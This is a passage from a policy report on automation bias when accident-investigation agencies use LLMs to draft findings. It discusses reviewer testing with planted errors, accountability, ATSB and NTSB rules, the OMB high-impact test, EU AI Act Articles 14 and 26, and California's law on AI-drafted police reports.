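If reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and find six real ones, there were probably about ten real errors, and about four remain. This estimate holds only if the real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. If reviewers catch just 30% of the real errors, there were about 20, and 14 remain. A tester who plants mostly wrong dates will therefore get a reassuring estimate that is unreliable for overstated causes.

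Planting errors in drafts of open investigations would show reviewers' normal behaviour more accurately than testing them on closed cases. It might also keep them alert, since people in Parasuraman's experiment monitored a machine better when its performance kept changing. But an investigator could later remember a planted detail as evidence, as readers of false police reports did in the experiment by Spearing's team, and somebody might forget to remove it before publication. Closed cases are safer, although reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder.

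### Training and accountability

Training appeals to agencies because it is easy to organise. MacLean's short lesson on tunnel vision helped some investigators, and Skitka's training on automation errors reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Training might therefore help an investigator challenge a bad sentence in an AI draft more than it helps her notice that the draft leaves out a witness.

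*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. For investigators, a useful standard would include practice with the particular tool on closed cases, including some where it fails. CSET also concludes from its comparison of Airbus and Boeing that interface design can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots. A one-day course therefore won't make up for software that displays a proposed cause at the top of every file.

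People who are accountable for accuracy expect to justify their decisions to somebody, and several experiments suggest that this can help. In simulated cockpit tasks, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, found less automation bias among people who felt accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a test in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

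The evidence from professionals is weaker, since Mosier and colleagues tried to make airline pilots more accountable and found no significant effect. How people have to answer for their decisions may explain some of the difference. Wilkins cites a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but notes that an authority figure was present in earlier studies. A signature box on a form is a much weaker reminder, so an agency that wants the benefit should probably have the reviewer explain a finding in person to someone who asks to see the evidence.

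The ATSB's safety factor review already requires a team to present its case to managers. The review could include a few minutes on findings that came from an AI draft, with the original documents open. The managers should choose the findings without warning, because a team that knows which ones to expect will check only those. They should also not reveal their opinions, or the team may prepare arguments for the managers' view.

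Accountability could do harm if reviewers are blamed for every error they miss. A reviewer who expects punishment may rewrite sound passages to show that she did something, or stop reporting her mistakes. Apart from any legal duty, it makes more sense to hold her responsible for doing the agreed checks honestly than for a perfect result.

### When the checks become routine or cost too much

Reviewers can complete any of these procedures without thinking. After fifty reports, an investigator may fill in "alternative causes considered" by typing "equipment failure: no evidence" without considering the possibility. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. The article is a commentary and does not test this claim, but its description fits an understaffed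 investigation office well. Flight Safety Foundation proposes mandatory human review before AI-generated insights lead to safety actions. This would give someone the opportunity to examine the insights but would not ensure that they did so.

A review form entry that takes some thought is harder to fake than a ticked box. The form could ask which single piece of evidence would most change the reviewer's mind, or which document the reviewer opened that the draft did not cite. Reviewers will find ways to answer these questions from habit too, so the agency would have to change them occasionally and compare the answers with the results of tests that plant errors in drafts.

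The checks may also use up all the time the tool saves. Suppose an investigator would need 40 hours to write an analysis herself. With an LLM, she spends two hours preparing the files and eight on extra procedures such as her advance notes and the provenance record. That leaves 30 hours to check the draft. If it contains 120 factual claims, she can spend an average of 15 minutes on each before the LLM no longer saves her time. A time in a logbook may take two minutes to confirm, but a sentence that summarises thirty interviews could take a day.

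An automated aid may save less effort than people expect, even when they do no extra checks. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult.

A sensible compromise is to check every statement that supports a finding or recommendation, and a random sample of the rest. The agency should record how long this takes for each kind of report. If checking a draft takes longer than writing one, the agency can stop using AI drafts for that kind of report and keep the tools that are worth using. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) argues that studies of AI for clinicians concentrate on trust, reliance and performance and so miss other ways AI can be valuable. An investigator might likewise get little from an LLM's draft but a great deal from a search that finds a similar brake failure in a report from 2004.

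## Rules on permitted use, disclosure and responsibility

A busy investigator is more likely to check an AI draft properly if her agency requires it. The Australian and American agencies' published rules mostly cover which AI tools staff may use and who approves them. They give much less detail on how to check what the tools produce.

### Limits at the ATSB and the NTSB

In its first AI statement, from March 2025, the ATSB said it did not use AI to deliver any of its services, although it had taken part in a government trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. It kept that wording until May 2026, according to a revision history of the statement. Under the current version, staff may use AI to summarise and draft documents. The main limit on investigators is that AI may not make decisions or findings, and the ATSB adds that "all investigative conclusions remain the result of human analysis".

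ATSB staff must verify that AI-generated content is accurate, fair and up to the bureau's standards before using it "in an official capacity". This rule may not cover an investigator who reads an AI summary to decide which witness to call back, yet an AI suggestion caused harm at about that stage in the ferry example. The ATSB also promises human review of all AI outputs, which would include the summary, but it doesn't specify when the review happens or what the reviewer has to read.

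All ATSB staff take a basic course on AI, and users of the main tools get extra training that covers "awareness of bias". This could mean bias in the system's output or the investigator's tendency to follow that output. Training only on biased output would do little to reduce over-reliance.

The NTSB's September 2025 plan concentrates on reviewing AI systems before deployment. The chief AI officer, chief data officer, chief information officer and a governance body of senior officials must all review each system. They consider whether it could influence accident conclusions, safety recommendations or public trust in the board's independence. If a system later turns out to violate the requirements, the NTSB must suspend it immediately and can terminate it if nobody can fix the problem in an acceptable time.

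"Influence" is apt because a drafting tool can influence a conclusion without deciding anything. But the NTSB doesn't say how much influence would lead it to refuse a tool or require extra checks, and in September 2025 it was still developing the assessment process. It was also revising its internal guidance on generative AI, which allows administrative uses with oversight and sets safeguards for "investigative functions". The plan doesn't specify whether summarizing interviews is an administrative use or an investigative function.

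Approval before deployment can't catch automation complacency either, since that develops after weeks of good output. The NTSB plans annual assessments and audits of the systems it uses. These could reveal complacency if the auditors examined how staff check drafts as well as how the software performs, but the plan doesn't require this.

### The "principal basis" test

The NTSB wrote its plan to comply with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget that also covers independent regulatory agencies. The memorandum's strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health or public safety.

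A safety recommendation is not binding, but the effect only has to be significant, so one that changes how aircraft fly around Washington would probably qualify. OMB also lists uses it presumes to be high-impact, including traffic control and medical diagnosis. Accident investigation is not on the list, but OMB tells agencies that the list is not exhaustive.

It is harder to decide whether an AI draft is a principal basis for a finding. OMB explains in a footnote that AI used in a high-impact decision is not itself high-impact if its output isn't actually a principal basis for the decision. A transcription tool would probably not count as high-impact if specialists checked every transcript against the recording. A summary of thirty interviews may well be the principal basis for everything investigators conclude about the witnesses if they read nothing else, but this is less likely if they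 also read the transcripts and use the summary to save time. Because the software is the same in both cases, the officials who classify it before deployment have to predict how carefully people will use it.

Federal agencies can't rule out a high-impact classification just by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, because OMB allows them to classify a use as high-impact whether or not a human oversees it.

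The agency must test a high-impact system in advance and write an impact assessment. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named individual signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system and periodically train and assess the people who use it. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive requirements in some circumstances, though the NTSB doesn't expect to grant any waivers.

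The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process. For a drafting tool, the most useful comparison would be between errors in reviewed AI drafts and errors in reports people write unaided, which agencies do not currently know. But OMB also accepts "qualitative analysis" and lists cost among the benefits to consider, so an agency could probably comply by estimating the hours saved.

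Federal agencies decide for themselves whether an AI tool is high-impact. Two agencies could buy the same drafting tool and reach opposite conclusions, and both might have a reasonable argument. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, warns of fragmented governance and uneven protection across the federal government.

### Whether drafting can stay separate from deciding

Suppose an ATSB team gave an LLM the file on the runaway wagon, read the paragraph it wrote, and then agreed at a meeting that the shunter had forgotten the handbrake. The team could truthfully report that people had made the finding, even though they had adopted the LLM's claim, possibly in its words.

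The ban on AI findings is still worth having. It prevents an agency from publishing a conclusion that no investigator has agreed to, and it means the team can't attribute the decision to the AI. But the ban only governs who makes the finding, so it can't by itself prevent an AI draft from influencing investigators who read it first.

The ATSB's practice of agreeing on the findings before anyone writes the analysis would be a stronger safeguard if the bureau explicitly extended it to AI drafts. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the date of the draft with the date of the meeting where the findings were agreed. An LLM could still overstate a finding when writing the analysis, for example by changing "may have contributed" to "caused", but a manager could catch that fairly easily by checking the draft against the agreed wording.

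Investigators need summaries before they reach any findings, so a rule about timing would not work here. An agency could instead forbid its teams to base a finding on evidence they know only from an AI summary. Teams could still use summaries to find their way around a large file, but if a finding depended on three of thirty interviews, somebody would have to read those three. This would take far less time than reading all thirty, but it would not recover a remark that the summary had left out of the other twenty-seven.

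Other public bodies have the same difficulty. The Transportation Appeal Tribunal of Canada's *Policy on the use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) recognises that AI raises issues for both decision-making and decision-writing. It defines AI tools as supporting human work without exercising judgment or discretion. This reasonably describes the authority the tribunal gives the tools, but it doesn't establish how much they affect the result. For example, if a tool drafts "because" instead of "possibly because", the wording expresses a judgment about the evidence, even though the tool has no authority to decide anything.

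Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, discuss a case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final decision on a loan rested decisively on the automated score, even if the person responsible had the power to decide otherwise. The case concerned data-protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about individuals and would not normally apply to a finding in a no-blame accident report. But the court's reasoning is useful for the runaway wagon example, because the team's power to reject the LLM's paragraph is not evidence that anybody seriously considered rejecting it.

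### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act refers to automation bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems, usually the companies that develop them, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

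Article 26 requires the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention automation bias. If these rules applied to a drafting tool for accident reports, the software company would therefore have to make investigators aware of the bias, while the investigators' agency would set the deadlines and workloads that make it worse.

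Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but psychologists also attribute automation bias to tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to account for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty wherever they control the causes. This is a plausible reading of the two articles together, though the Act doesn't state it.

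They also worry that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. A notice would probably achieve little, since neither the word "Verify" on Skitka's screens nor labels on AI-generated messages made much difference. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to show that its measures work.

Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong finding can't prove automation bias, since the investigator might have made the same mistake without the AI draft. A court would normally need evidence from many decisions, and re-enacting the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is more practical. An expert might notice from the time stamps, for example, that a reviewer approved forty pages in three minutes. Someone would still have to establish what the right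 decision was, which is often disputed in accident investigations.

They also object that the Act could encourage providers to overcorrect. Because it mentions people relying too much on AI but not people wrongly rejecting it, a provider could protect itself by making its system express doubt about everything. If a draft report attached the same warning to the time of the accident and to its cause, the warning would not help an investigator decide which to check first.

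Laux and Ruschemeier acknowledge that the Act's wording may be weak partly because researchers do not fully understand what causes automation bias or how it interacts with other biases, such as people's tendency to distrust an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. They therefore propose that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirement could then become stricter as the evidence improved, without an amendment to the Act.

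The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Even then, most tools for accident investigation will probably fall outside them. An LLM that drafts reports is not a safety component of a vehicle or a lift, so the rules for regulated products should not cover it. Accident investigation is also not one of the listed areas, which Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

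Critical infrastructure seems the closest area, at least for a rail accident, but a report on an accident that has already happened would be hard to fit into it. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system in this area must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and merely informative functions do not count, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines AI systems*. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges.

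The classification depends on what a system is for, so a system used after a workplace accident could be classified differently. If the wagon's owner used an AI system designed for personnel decisions to decide whether to dismiss the shunter, that use might come under the employment category. A tool that helped the police evaluate evidence against him might come under the law enforcement category. An employer that uses the same software for its safety inquiry and its disciplinary case should take legal advice before assuming that the Act doesn't apply.

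A provider whose system falls within a listed area can still claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Laux and Ruschemeier object that the provider assesses this itself, without prior review by a regulator. A provider may honestly describe its system as mere support for a human decision, even though automation bias gives it far more influence in practice. The draft guidelines narrow this gap slightly. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that involving a person does not change a system's purpose, and so does not make a high-risk system low-risk.

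When a European investigation agency buys a drafting tool, it could go beyond the Act's requirements and oblige the supplier by contract to show how often professional users accept known errors in the tool's drafts. Suppliers might not have these figures, but that would also be useful for the agency to know.

### Keeping the first draft

California's law on AI-assisted police reports, SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025, is more specific about records than either safety agency. Legislators decided that police forces using AI drafting tools should keep better records, although supporters of the tools emphasise the time they can save, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025).

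California's *Penal Code section 13663* requires a police report written with AI to identify each AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign the report to verify that they have reviewed its contents and that the facts are true and correct. The police force must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail showing who used the AI system and which recordings the draft was based on.

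The EFF, a digital-rights group that supported the bill, values the retained draft because judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare it with the final report and see which parts the officer wrote. That comparison would be even more useful in an accident investigation, where a single word, such as the "because" in the wagon draft, can change the reported cause.

Safety agencies would need to adapt the law. It covers systems that draft narratives from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, so it doesn't clearly apply to a general chatbot that works from typed notes. It also requires keeping only the first AI draft. An accident investigation can last a year, and an LLM might rewrite the analysis several times in that period, so the agency would need to keep every AI version that someone used.

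Readers of an accident report would learn little from California's disclosure sentence, because it would be equally true whether AI had typed up one interview or written the whole analysis. A short list of the passages that began as AI text would be more helpful. Managers and the organisations involved should receive the list while they can still correct the draft. Deloitte's client had no such list and checked web links.

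An investigator also can't certify that an inference is "true and correct" as an officer can certify the facts of an arrest she made. The investigator could more honestly certify that she had opened the evidence for each finding and that it supported the wording, although her signature would not prove that she had done so.

The law also provides that an AI draft is not the officer's statement unless it becomes the official report. A similar rule would be important in a safety investigation, because without it a lawyer could take an abandoned draft that blamed the shunter and present it as the agency's original view. For the same reason, an agency should think carefully before publishing its first drafts. A defendant in a criminal case benefits from seeing how the accusation developed, but an accident report is not supposed to accuse anyone, and a rejected draft might accuse a person by name.

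Agencies could sensibly keep AI drafts confidential but let auditors and later investigators read them. However, staff who expect others to read every discarded draft may switch to a chatbot that leaves no record. Public records rules may already require some agencies to keep AI drafts, but neither the ATSB's statement nor the NTSB's plan requires staff to keep the first draft or to disclose the use of AI in an individual report.

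### Who answers for a wrong finding

If the ATSB published a report that wrongly blamed the shunter, several people would share responsibility: the staff member who verified the AI text, the managers who agreed to the finding, and the commissioners who approved the report. The chief operating officer is accountable for the bureau's use of AI, which is different from being accountable for a particular finding, such as whether a handbrake was on. Similarly, at the NTSB, the owner of an AI project is responsible for managing the system's risks, while the board adopts the reports.

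This separation is reasonable as long as the person in charge of the tool is told about wrong findings. Otherwise the agency might correct one report and leave the same fault in others. The ATSB and the NTSB both describe general oversight of their AI systems, but neither document explains how the people who approved the software would learn of an error found in a published report.

| Rule | Who answers for the checking | What they have to do | How anyone measures it |
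|---|---|---|---|
| ATSB statement | The staff member who verifies the text, and the chief operating officer for AI in general | Verify accuracy, fairness and compliance | No measure given |
| NTSB plan | The project owner, with senior officials overseeing | Manage the system's risks and document compliance | Tests and annual assessments of the system |
| OMB memorandum, for high-impact AI | The individual who accepts the risk, and the agency | Test and monitor the system, train and assess its users | The agency chooses |
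| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI | The provider for design, the deployer for staffing | Make human oversight effective | No measure in the Act |
| California Penal Code | The officer who signs | Review the contents and certify the facts | No measure given |

None of these rules requires reviewers to open the original evidence or record which documents they opened, or sets a target for the share of errors they should catch. An agency could comply with most of them without knowing whether its investigators read the drafts they approve.

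OMB's requirement to assess users comes closest to measuring how well people review drafts. An agency could meet it by planting errors in test drafts, but a quiz at the end of a training course would probably also be enough. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the gold standard might be to test each human oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect European lawmakers to be reluctant to impose that cost on every high-risk system. The cost would be more manageable for an investigation agency with one drafting tool, especially if several agencies shared the test.

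An international rule could encourage them to share it. According to Thormodsson (2026), in *Update from ICAO Accident Investigation Section*, ICAO's Accident Investigation Panel agreed in May 2026 to develop guidance on how investigation authorities use AI. The panel brings together 36 countries and seven international organisations. No draft or timetable is known to have appeared by early October. Outsiders can't easily follow the work because, according to ICAO's *Accident Investigation Panel*, only members have access to the panel's web portal.

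The guidance will probably carry less weight than a Standard in Annex 13. The next amendment to Annex 13 applies from November 2028. Thormodsson describes it as reinforcing the independence and credibility of investigations, for example by letting a country delegate an inquiry or invite observers, and he doesn't mention AI. Any binding rule on AI may therefore not come until a later amendment, and it would cover only aviation.

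Even if the panel produces only guidance, ICAO could recommend that the investigating authority tell the countries commenting on a draft report which passages began as AI-generated text. Their experts would then know where to ask for evidence before the authority published its findings.
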